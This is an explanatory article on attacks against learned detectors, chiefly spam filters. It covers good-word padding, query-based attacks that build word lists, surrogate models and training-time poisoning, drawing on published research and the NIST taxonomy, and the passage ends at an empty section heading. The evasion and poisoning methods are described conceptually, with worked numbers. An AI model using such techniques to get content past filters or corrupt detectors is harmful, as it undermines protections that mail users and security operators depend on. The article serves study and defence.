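# Attacks that manipulate the inputs of deployed classifiers: Bayesian poisoning of spam filters, the Cylance malware detector bypass and similar reports

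## How learned detectors decide and how their inputs can be attacked

A learned detector is a program that uses a rule derived from labelled examples to separate harmful items from harmless ones. Spam filters, antivirus products and network intrusion detection systems all use such programs. Anyone who sends an email or file to a detector controls its contents, and since the early 2000s spammers and researchers have used that control to make detectors give wrong answers. Changing the item the detector reads, or the examples it learns from, can be enough, without breaking into a computer or altering any code.

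### From labelled examples to a verdict

Training starts with items that people have already labeled. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek built two spam filters from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate mail ("ham"). The training software reduces each message to features, which are measured properties such as whether a word appears in the subject line or an entry appears in the header. Lowd and Meek kept just under 290,000 features. For a malware detector, a feature might be a string of text inside a program.

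The software then gives each feature a weight. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind when Lowd and Meek wrote, the weight of a word depends on how much more often it turns up in spam than in ham. The filter adds the weights:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{ham})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Words typical of spam have positive weights, and words typical of legitimate mail have negative ones. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is "naive" because it wrongly treats the words as independent of one another within each class.

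Suppose a filter counts only the words present in a message and has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, so that the first term is zero. "Refinance" occurs in 200 of the spam messages and 10 of the ham, a ratio of 20, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. "Free" occurs in 300 spam and 100 ham messages, for a weight of about 1.1. "Meeting" occurs in 10 spam and 100 ham messages, for a weight of about −2.3. A message with "refinance" and "free" scores 4.1, while one with "free" and "meeting" scores −1.2.

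Where to put the threshold is a separate decision. Say that the filter's operator tries it on 100 new spam messages and 100 new ham messages, and gets these results:

| Threshold | Spam let through (false negatives) | Ham blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 2 | 15 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 0 | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Lowering the threshold catches more spam and blocks more ham. No setting removes both errors, because some ham scores higher than some spam.

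The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that a false negative causes slight irritation, whereas a false positive can destroy an important message without a trace. The organisers of a 2003 data-mining competition therefore capped false positives at 1%, and one early group of researchers blocked a message only if the filter put the probability of spam above 0.999. Such caution can make a filter easier to evade. Lowd and Meek compared their filters at a false positive rate of 10%, which they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, they found the filters more vulnerable to added words. In the invented example, too, a message that scores 4.1 has to lose 4.1 points to get under a threshold of 0 but only 2.1 to get under a threshold of 2.

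### Evasion and training-time poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the 2025 edition of a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks first by whether they happen while the model is learning or after its owner deploys it.

In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker changes an item so that the detector misclassifies it. If a spammer adds the word "meeting" to the message about free refinancing, its score drops from 4.1 to 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2, so the message gets through. The attack doesn't change the filter, which still classifies ordinary mail correctly.

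Evasion of this kind raises only the false negative rate, since the attacker has no reason to alter other people's legitimate messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a paper on Bayesian methods with the same title as the NIST taxonomy, reports a small test on a public spam dataset. When the attacker inserted a word common in legitimate mail into spam, the filter's false negative rate rose from 0.19 to 0.50 on average, and its false positive rate did not change. The result varied considerably across random splits of the data (the standard deviation under attack was 0.25), so the size of the rise is much less certain than its direction.

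An item altered to evade a detector must also still work. Vassilev and colleagues note that changes that work on images often fail in security settings, where an altered program must still run and altered network traffic must still follow the rules of its format. Adding harmless material is attractive because it can leave the working parts unchanged.

Training-time poisoning happens earlier. The attacker places items in the detector's training data to make the detector misclassify inputs later. Suppose someone sends our filter's owner 100 spam messages containing "meeting" and none of the other listed words. The owner correctly marks them as spam, and the filter retrains. "Meeting" now occurs in 10% of spam messages (110 of 1,100) and 10% of ham messages (100 of 1,000), so its weight becomes zero. The score of the innocent message with "free" and "meeting" rises from −1.2 to about 1.1, and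 a filter with its threshold at 0 will block it.

Nobody in that example applied a false label. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning, where the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. They consider it a realistic threat to malware detectors too, because attackers can submit files to the platforms where security companies share samples, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels. They also classify attacks by aim. Evasion violates a model's integrity because it makes the model produce the answer the attacker wants. Poisoning that degrades a whole spam filter is an attack on availability, because people switch off a filter that blocks enough real mail.

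In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) found that people used the popular term "Bayesian poisoning" for two kinds of attack. Type I attacks get spam delivered, while type II attacks cause false positives by turning innocent words into evidence of spam. He classifies attacks by their effect rather than by when they happen. The two classifications don't match exactly, because poisoned training data can also help spam get through, for instance by diluting the weights of spammy words.

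### What the attacker knows

In a 2004 talk, Graham-Cumming also distinguished between passive and active attacks. In a passive attack, the spammer adds words to a message but doesn't learn what happened to it. In an active attack, the spammer gets feedback, for example from a remote image that loads from the spammer's server when the recipient opens the email. Lowd and Meek adopted the same terms. They describe passive attacks as educated guesses about which words are good, and active attacks as experiments with test messages. The experiments yield much better word lists but require an ordinary user's access to the filter. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still uses both terms.

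The NIST taxonomy instead classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model structure. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between "gray-box", such as when the attacker knows the features but not the weights. Active and passive attacks on a spam filter are thus both normally black-box, but only an active attacker can query the filter.

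Some detectors return a score, so an attacker who queries them can see whether a change to the input helped even slightly. Others return only a verdict, and the attacker must search for the point at which it flips. Vassilev and colleagues report that even then, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also use the answers to train a surrogate model that imitates the detector, develop an attack with full white-box knowledge of the surrogate, and then try it on the original. This often succeeds because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

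Much of the research literature focuses on white-box attacks, which test a system against the worst case but are probably a poor guide to what criminals do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors. These attacks use a model's internals to calculate how each small change to the input would change the score. Outsiders normally cannot see those internals, and the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever evaded an intrusion detector this way. It describes simple changes, made blind, as the most practical.

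Successful intruders do not publish their methods, so absence of evidence is weak support, but there is also some direct observation. Vassilev and colleagues describe another study by Apruzzese's group, of a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a real site to steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated by cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, so the study could have missed cleverer attacks.

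### Failures in the model and failures around it

A model design failure is a wrong output that comes from what the model learned, or from the features it relies on, while the surrounding software works as specified. An infrastructure failure is a security failure in the servers, code, access rights or dependencies around the model. A spammer who gets a message through by adding the word "meeting" exploits the filter's learned weights, so securing the server would not change the result. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and switches the filter off exploits an infrastructure failure. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction by limiting their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaving attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity.

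"Model design failure" is a descriptive label, not a term taken from a standard, and it fits evasion better than poisoning. A poisoning attacker reaches the learned weights through the supply of training data, and some of the remedies are ordinary security measures. For poisoning aimed at particular targets, Vassilev and colleagues list access controls on training data and checks on where the data came from. The label still partly fits poisoning, because a poisoned filter also runs exactly as its programmers intended and the error is in its learned weights. Anyone who classifies a poisoning case therefore has to say whether they mean the error in the weights or the attacker's route through the training data.

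Outsiders often cannot tell what went wrong. For *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), annotators used public reports to judge each system's purpose, methods and technical failures, and marked each judgement as "known" or "potential". Slightly more than half of the judgements for the first 41 incidents were "potential".

### Why detectors attract persistent attack

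A program that identifies flowers in photographs makes mistakes, but hardly anyone profits from them. A detector's mistakes are worth money to the people whose items it examines. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the situation as a game. Their adversary gains something from each false negative and pays a cost for each feature changed. For every blocked item the adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that would bring the score under the threshold, and makes them only if

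$$W < \Delta U$$

where *W* is the total cost of those changes and Δ*U* is what the adversary gains if the item passes instead of being caught. A spammer will not rewrite an advertisement until it no longer sells anything. In the invented example *W* is the cost of one extra word, which is close to nothing.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows the filter's weights, though they conceded that this is unlikely in practice. An attacker without this knowledge still has reason to try to evade the filter, because after a wrong guess they can usually send another message. When the defender adapts, the attacker looks for the next easiest change, in what Dalvi and colleagues call a "never-ending game". Fawcett lists some early moves in this game. Spammers broke up words that suggested spam with stray punctuation or meaningless HTML. Some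 filters then stripped out the clutter and counted it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with common English words to confuse filters that weigh each word separately.

Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to attacks. The word "christmas" becomes more common in spam towards the end of the year, and a filter can adapt by learning from recent mail. An adversary's changes are harder to keep up with because they depend on the filter. The better the filter becomes at using a feature, the more reason the adversary has to alter that feature.

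### Vulnerabilities, demonstrations and incidents

Reports of attacks on detectors cover events that differ greatly in seriousness. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, uses the usual cybersecurity definitions, in which a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit and an attack is the realization of a specific threat. It defines an incident broadly, as anything that "actually or potentially" jeopardizes a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, including what testers find when an organisation asks them to attack its own product. Pittaras and McGregor use "incident" for public reports of harms and failures of deployed systems, which would exclude many of those tests.

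It is easier to judge how much damage evasion has done if vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and incidents with victims are kept separate. A filter that gives "meeting" a large negative weight has a vulnerability even if nobody ever exploits it. A researcher who gets a test message past the filter shows that the vulnerability can be exploited, without harming anyone. Vassilev and colleagues classify the well-known bypasses of Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection as work by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

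Face recognition provides an example of evasion with a victim. ID.me, a company whose service several US state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks and some with deepfakes. The figure does not show how many succeeded. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man got fake driving licences past the service by wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

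## Spam padded with legitimate words

A good-word attack is a form of evasion in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message so that a filter lets it through. It is one of the attacks that people called "Bayesian poisoning". Filter developers and academic researchers tested it in the mid-2000s, and their results ranged from almost complete failure to almost complete success. The results depended heavily on which words they added and whose mail the filter was trained on.

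### How added words change the odds

The naive Bayes score in the previous section was a sum of logarithms. Without the logarithms, the same rule multiplies odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid \text{message})}{P(\text{ham} \mid \text{message})} = \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{ham})}$$

The first fraction on the right gives the starting odds, and each word multiplies them by its own ratio. A word that is 20 times as likely in spam as in ham multiplies the odds by 20, and one that is 4 times as likely in ham as in spam divides them by 4.

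Suppose spam and ham are equally common, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the filter blocks any message with a spam probability above 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. A message contains three words that are each 20 times as likely to appear in spam as in ham. Its odds of being spam are 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds five words that are each 4 times as likely to appear in ham as in spam. These divide the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, leaving about 7.8 to 1. This is a spam probability of 0.89, just under the threshold, so the message gets through. Four added words would have left odds of about 31 to 1, and the filter would still have blocked the message.

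The three spammy words are still in the message and still count in full, but the added words outweigh them. A word that is equally common in spam and ham has a ratio of 1, so adding thousands of such words would not change the odds.

Even a very weak ham word can work if the filter counts every repetition, as Graham-Cumming's mail filter POPFile did. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had scored at about 5,800 to 1 in favour of spam and added the word "one" to it 1,000 times. For this user "one" was almost neutral, with a probability of 0.46 for spam and 0.54 for ham, so each copy multiplied the odds of spam by about 0.87. A thousand copies multiplied them by roughly 10⁻⁶², and POPFile classified the advertisement as ham with near certainty. By the same arithmetic, 61 copies would have tipped the odds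 towards ham.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming also examined the word databases of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50% and 80% of the most common English words were more indicative of ham than of spam. A spammer who picked a common word at random and repeated it enough times could expect to succeed at about that rate. The trick relied on POPFile counting repetitions within a message, which other filters of the time, such as SpamBayes and DSPAM, ignored.

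### Graham's filter and its fifteen words

The programmer Paul Graham did much to popularize Bayesian filters. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes one he trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones from his own mail. The filter gives each word a spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99, or 0.4 if it has never seen the word. To score a message, it uses only the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from the neutral value of 0.5. It combines those probabilities, assuming that spam and legitimate mail are equally likely at the start, and blocks the message if the result exceeds 0.9. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

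Random padding is less effective against a filter that scores only the most telling words. Graham explained in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that neutral words such as "onion", however many the spammer adds, cannot displace "viagra" from the fifteen words scored.

The limit also keeps out mildly good words. Suppose a long spam message contains fifteen words that are each 20 times more likely in spam, and the spammer adds fifty words that are each 4 times more likely in ham. In a filter that counts every word, the odds would swing from about 3 × 10¹⁹ to 1 in favour of spam to about 4 × 10¹⁰ to 1 in favour of ham. The odds in Graham's filter would not change, because the padding words are closer to neutral than the spam words. A word that is 20 times more likely in spam has a probability of 0.95, which is 0.45 away from neutral. The padding words have a probability of 0.20, which is 0.30 away, so none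 of them is among the fifteen words the filter counts.

Well-chosen padding does get into the fifteen words that the filter scores. A word that appeared repeatedly in the filter's legitimate training mail and never in its spam has a spam probability of 0.01, which is further from neutral than 0.95. Each such word displaces a spam word from the fifteen and divides the odds of spam by 99. Six of them would lower the long message's spam probability to about 0.35.

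Graham had seen this happen by accident. One spam message got through his filter because it contained "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", the name of a friend. Those five words divided the odds that the message was spam by about 9.5 billion, while the three spammiest of the fifteen words the filter scored multiplied them by only about 22,000. Someone also mailed him *A Plan for Spam* itself, which is full of spam vocabulary. The filter gave it the minimum possible spam probability because innocent words had displaced the spammy ones.

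Graham doubted that spammers could do the same on purpose. The words that most strongly mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of friends and terms from their work, which differ between recipients. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in Graham's legitimate mail and never in his spam, so it worked as a kind of password to his inbox. He also pointed out that much of the evidence against a typical spam message is in its headers, the technical lines that record where it came from, which don't change when a spammer rewrites the body.

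For people with a public presence, the personal words turned out to be less secret than Graham had thought. In the newsgroup post *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that about 40% of the uncommon words found near his email address online were "pure ham" to his filter. A program that collects addresses from web pages could collect such words on the same visit. However, this test used only one man's mail, and a person who seldom posts online would give away much less.

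### Random words, with and without feedback

In a 2004 talk at a conference at MIT, Graham-Cumming presented a passive and an active attack on POPFile. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam message. He recalled two years later that only 0.04% of the padded messages got through.

In the active attack he again added random words, but also put a remote image, or "web bug", in each message. Whenever the image showed that a message had got through, he used the words added to that message to train a second Bayesian filter. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

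Graham-Cumming himself called this impractical. A spammer would have to send thousands of messages to every mailbox, and a word list built for one person's filter might not work on another's. The attack also fails when a mail program doesn't load remote images. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed a Windows update that made Outlook Express block images from senders outside the user's address book, because it would deprive spammers of this feedback.

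Wittel and Wu pointed out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that Graham-Cumming's attack is more useful to a spammer when many people share a filter, because one word list then works for all of them. They also noted that web bugs are an unreliable signal, because a loaded image shows that something opened the message, but not that the filter failed to mark it as spam.

### Common English words

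Wittel and Wu presented their own experiment in 2004, testing whether common words make better padding than words drawn from a whole dictionary, most of which rarely appear in email. Their test message was a very short advertisement for a spyware remover, with a sender, a subject line, one sentence and a link. They padded it with 10 to 400 words and made 1,000 versions at each length. One series used random words from a dictionary, and the other used words from a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed.

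They ran every version through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, using 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public archives as training mail. SpamBayes learned from all of these messages, while CRM114 learned only from those it got wrong, as its documentation recommended. SpamBayes classifies mail as spam, ham or "unsure", and gave these results for each set of 1,000 messages:

| Words added | Dictionary words: ham | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: ham | Common words: unsure |
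|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 228 |
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

Adding common words worked about as well as adding four times as many dictionary words. With 50 common words added, SpamBayes classified almost every message as "unsure" but none as ham. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words got a message past SpamBayes, which is right only if "unsure" counts as getting past.

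CRM114 classified every padded message as spam, whichever list the words came from. Common words raised its median spam score. CRM114 uses patterns of several words as well as single words, as Graham noted in *So Far, So Good* (2003). Wittel and Wu thought the random strings of common words might have contained sequences that CRM114 had learned to associate with spam. If so, a list of good words is of little use unless the words are also in a plausible order.

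The result for SpamBayes surprised its developers. Meyer (2004) raised several objections on their mailing list, in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. The test message had only two header lines, so the filter lacked much of the evidence it normally uses. The ham and the spam came from different collections, which can teach a filter to recognise the collection instead of the spam. Wittel and Wu had also edited the list of common words, so the attack used words they already believed to be neutral or good.

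Meyer repeated the experiment with public mail and also found the attack effective. Of 1,000 messages padded with 100 common words, 781 were classified as ham. He then trained SpamBayes on his own ham and spam and used the same advertisement. SpamBayes classified no padded message as ham, at any length from 10 to 400 words or under any of the three training methods he tried.

Padding still had some effect on Meyer's personal filter. When he trained it on all his messages, as Wittel and Wu had done, 300 added words moved 903 of 1,000 messages into "unsure". With the other two training methods, long padding backfired, and SpamBayes marked more than 900 of the 1,000 messages with 400 added words as spam. The unpadded advertisement scored 0.93 with the public mail and 0.998 with Meyer's own, so the padding had less evidence of spam to outweigh in the public test.

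### Words that are common in English and rare in spam

Both of these tests used a single advertisement. Lowd and Meek tested the attack on all the spam blocked by their filters, which were trained on pooled mail from many Hotmail users.

One of the two filters used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. Both methods add up one weight per feature, but naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, while maximum entropy training chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. When both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

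To measure the attacks, Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked message scored exactly 1 point above the threshold. Adding a list of words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words have an average weight of −0.01, the spammer needs 100 of them.

They used this measure to compare several ways of choosing words. Three were passive:

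- random words from a dictionary;
- the most frequent words in news articles, in written or spoken English, or in Usenet discussion groups;
- words that are much more frequent in one of these sources than in a public archive of spam.

The last method approximates a naive Bayes filter's calculation, using public text in place of the private mail that the spammer cannot see.

The active attacks start with one message that the filter passes and another that it blocks. The attacker changes the first into the second word by word until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so one probably lies just below the threshold and the other just above it. The attacker then adds each word from a dictionary, one at a time, to the blocked version. Any word that gets it past the filter is a good word.

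The attacker can stop once the list is long enough or keep looking for the strongest words. To find them, the attacker adds a spammy word to the borderline message and checks which good words can still get it past the filter. Repeating this with other spammy words gradually sorts the good words by strength.

The number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of test messages in brackets, was as follows:

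| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | makes spam easier to catch | makes spam easier to catch |
| Frequent English words, best source | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Frequent in English and rare in spam, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

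Later authors often cite 112 and 149 for the passive attack, but these figures somewhat overstate its effectiveness. Lowd and Meek calculated them from the average weights of the words and did not run passively padded messages through the filters. Each figure also relies on the text source that best suited the filter, which was a set of Reuters articles from 1987 for naive Bayes and Usenet postings from 1992 for maximum entropy. Swapping the sources raises the numbers to 257 and 735. A spammer without feedback would not know which source to use. Even so, public text more than ten years old could supply useful words.

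Lowd and Meek tested the active attacks directly by adding words to each blocked message, chosen at random from a list of 1,000 they had found by querying the filter. They stopped when the message got through or when they had added 100 words. The amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked fell by 63% with the first good words found and by 87% with the strongest words. For the maximum entropy filter, it fell by more than 99% with either set of words. Neither filter had yet learned from any of the padded messages.

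The maximum entropy filter, which was better at classifying ordinary mail, was therefore much worse at resisting an attacker who could query it. Lowd and Meek attributed this to the filter's larger weights. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of what the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the strongest good word in naive Bayes. When they trained a maximum entropy filter with smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, which supports their explanation.

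Whether it is worth sending 60,000 test messages depends on how many mailboxes are behind the filter. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through. For a filter that protects 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many.

### Why the results differ

The researchers disagreed most about random words. Graham expected them to make little difference, because most dictionary words appear in neither spam nor ham and so have neutral probabilities. Graham-Cumming and Lowd and Meek found that random words made spam easier to catch. By 2004 many spammers were already adding them, and ordinary correspondents rarely use many of them, so filters had seen them mainly in spam. Random padding worked only against SpamBayes, in Wittel and Wu's test, and they suggested that their training mail or the way the filter calculates its scores might explain the difference.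 The training mail is likely part of the explanation, because Meyer, using his own mail, could not get any message classified as ham even with common words.

Results for common words also varied widely. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues summarised earlier work as showing that a spammer needs 50 to 1,000 of them. This range combines answers to two different questions. The lower figure comes from Wittel and Wu, who used one short message and counted "unsure" as a success. The higher one comes from Lowd and Meek, who asked how to get half of all blocked spam through a filter with ample header information.

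A shared filter can't make use of a word like "Lisp", which is strong evidence of legitimate mail for one person but means nothing for most others. It also treats the same words as good for every recipient, so a list of words that gets spam past it once will work for everyone, and a spammer can find that list by opening an account and sending test messages to it. With personal filters, the spammer has to start again for each recipient. Graham-Cumming's active attack was therefore a curiosity against one POPFile user, while a similar approach was a plausible threat to a service the size of Hotmail.

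Feedback also cut the number of words needed against the maximum entropy filter from 149 to 20, or to 9 if the attacker was patient.

### What spammers gained

*Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004) reported in January 2004 that, according to antispam experts, filter-foiling gibberish was rapidly becoming a common component of spam. Its example was a message for a sexual stimulant that contained strings such as "daphnia blue-crested fish cattle". Spammers' use of padding shows that they considered it worth trying, but it is weak evidence that padding worked, since software can add the words automatically and the extra text costs almost nothing to send.

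Reports from people who ran Bayesian filters at the time suggest that padding spam with legitimate words mostly didn't work. In August 2003 Graham wrote that for a couple of months he had been seeing spam that seemed designed to beat such filters. Some of it contained random dictionary words, and some had long passages from books or news articles attached. His filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam. He observed that a news article doesn't look like spam, but it doesn't look much like a particular person's mail either. The messages that got through were mostly a line or two of bland text with a link, which avoided spammy words instead of outweighing them.

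Graham was judging from his own inbox, and he was the best-known advocate of Bayesian filtering. Vendors also had a commercial interest in the question. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, claimed that padding worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little or no effect. Graham-Cumming, who had written a Bayesian filter himself, concluded that the attacks were real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

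Many filters also used evidence that padding could not affect. Karlberger and colleagues encountered this problem in a related attack, in which their software replaced spammy words with synonyms instead of adding legitimate ones. When they tested it on 100 spam messages from May 2007, the number that DSPAM missed rose from 25 to 56, but the number rose only from 25 to 32 for SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 for Gmail.

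SpamAssassin adds up points from many checks and marks a message as spam at 5 points. Its Bayesian check could contribute between −2.6 and 3.5 points, so an attack on the words, whether by substitution or padding, could lower a message's total by at most about 6. A single link to an address on a block list sometimes added more than 10. The substitutions cut the share of messages with the Bayesian check's highest spam score from 30% to 2%, but often this wasn't enough to change SpamAssassin's verdict.

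None of this work measured how many extra messages spammers delivered by padding, or how much they earned from them. Lowd and Meek showed that a well-informed attacker could have got most spam past a filter trained on Hotmail users' mail, but their experiments could not show whether any spammer ran thousands of test messages and compiled such a list.

### How mail filtering has changed

These results are about twenty years old, and large mail services now rely on much more than the words in a message. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how they gradually adopted standards for checking that a server is authorised to send mail for a domain, such as the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). DMARC, a further standard from 2012, lets the owner of a domain specify what should happen to mail that fails those checks. The standards also gave services a better basis for judging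 a sender's reputation, which a sender can't improve by adding words to a message.

Filtering also became concentrated in a few large providers, which had enough data to train far more capable filters than smaller operators could. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that Gmail, Yahoo Mail and Outlook all use machine learning. In December 2024, Google claimed in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model let Gmail block 20% more spam than before.

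Research on evasion has continued with newer models. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* tests black-box attacks that alter characters, words or whole sentences to get messages past filters based on deep learning. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* says that little research has examined how well spam detectors built on large language models resist such attacks.

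## Spam filters corrupted through their training mail

If a filter blocks a spam message padded with innocent words and is later trained on it, the filter starts to count those words as evidence of spam. This is training-time poisoning, the other meaning of "Bayesian poisoning". Laboratory tests since 2004 have shown that it can make a filter block legitimate mail. In the attacks that mail providers have reported, spammers instead use large numbers of accounts to vote that their spam is legitimate.

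### The retraining loop

SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the filter adjusts its word probabilities when the user tells it whether a message is spam or ham. When a user marks a message as spam, the filter adds one to the spam count of every word in it, including the harmless ones.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues give a formula for a word's raw spam score in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). It is equivalent to

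$$P_S(w) = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

where *a* is the share of spam messages in the training mail that contain the word *w*, and *b* is the share of ham messages that contain it. The score is the probability that a message containing the word is spam, if spam and ham are equally common.

Suppose a company's filter has learned from 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages. "Invoice" occurs in 10 of the ham messages and 1 of the spam messages, so its score is

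$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.010} \approx 0.09$$

An attacker then sends the company 100 spam messages that contain "invoice". The staff correctly mark them as spam, and the filter retrains. The word now occurs in 101 of 1,100 spam messages, a share of about 0.092, and its score is

$$\frac{0.092}{0.092 + 0.010} \approx 0.90$$

The company's real invoices have not changed, but the word that used to help them get through the filter now counts heavily against them. The first nine attack messages alone would have made the word neutral.

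Words that appear in much of a person's legitimate mail are harder to poison. If "invoice" had occurred in 300 of the 1,000 ham messages, the attacker would have needed about 427 messages to make it neutral. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in a post that Boing Boing picked up in June 2004. He thought the attack might work better on a word that was about to become common, such as the name of a person in the news. For example, someone could have poisoned "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film.

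Poisoning one word rarely changes how a filter classifies a message. In the example, "invoice" used to divide the odds of spam by 10 and now multiplies them by about 9, a 92-fold change. If the filter previously put the odds for a real invoice at 10,000 to 1 in favour of ham, they would still be about 109 to 1. To get such a message blocked, an attacker has to poison several of its words.

The attacker also has to get mail into the training data, which Nelson and colleagues argue is easy. Some filters train on everything they receive. If the owner labels the training mail by hand, the attack messages still go in, correctly labeled as spam. Even if the filter trains only on its own mistakes, the attacker may be able to write a message that the filter misclassifies.

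### Early evidence and the vendors' dispute

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, ran an early test of this kind of poisoning. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages and added random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to every spam message, 2 in the subject line and 100 in the body. They then trained and tested a naive Bayes filter on the collection with and without the added words.

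The added words reduced the share of blocked messages that were spam from 84.7% to 67.1%. By rough calculation, the number of legitimate messages blocked rose from about 87 to about 235. For a second version of the filter, which ignored uninformative words, the share fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. Both versions caught slightly more spam than before, because the test spam contained the same added words, which the filter had learned to treat as signs of spam.

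Stern and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this outside a laboratory. All the spam in their experiment contained the added words, so a real attack would need all the most active spammers to cooperate. Each would have a reason to cheat, because a spammer who left the words out would get more mail through than the others. Filters that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also change slowly. If the filter in the "invoice" example had learned from 100,000 messages of each kind, with the word as common in each kind as before, 100 attack messages would raise the word's score only from 0.09 to 0.17.

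Users' reports conflicted. In May 2004 a SpamBayes user complained that spammers had been adding short stories and lists of innocent words since February, and that the filter now rated more than half of his spam no higher than "suspect". Montanaro (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, replied that he got lots of spam without having this problem, and suggested that the user's training database might contain mistakes. Neither could tell from this whether the padding was outweighing the spammy words in each message or had changed the filter's word scores.

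The vendors who disagreed about whether padding worked also conflated the two effects. Graham-Cumming's 2006 review of the dispute cites a white paper in which Postini claimed that padding also caused false positives, because users who corrected the filter's mistakes made good words look spammy. The published evidence for false positives in the review was an experiment by Stern and colleagues, which Graham-Cumming accepted as showing a real bias towards spam.

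Graham-Cumming also reported that Lowd and Meek had found retraining effective against all their good-word attacks, even when the retraining mail contained the attack messages. A filter retrained on spam padded with good words stops treating those words as signs of legitimate mail, so the padding no longer works. However, legitimate mail that uses the same words becomes more likely to be marked as spam. Graham-Cumming's conclusion that poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable applied to both kinds of attack.

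### Three spam messages against POPFile

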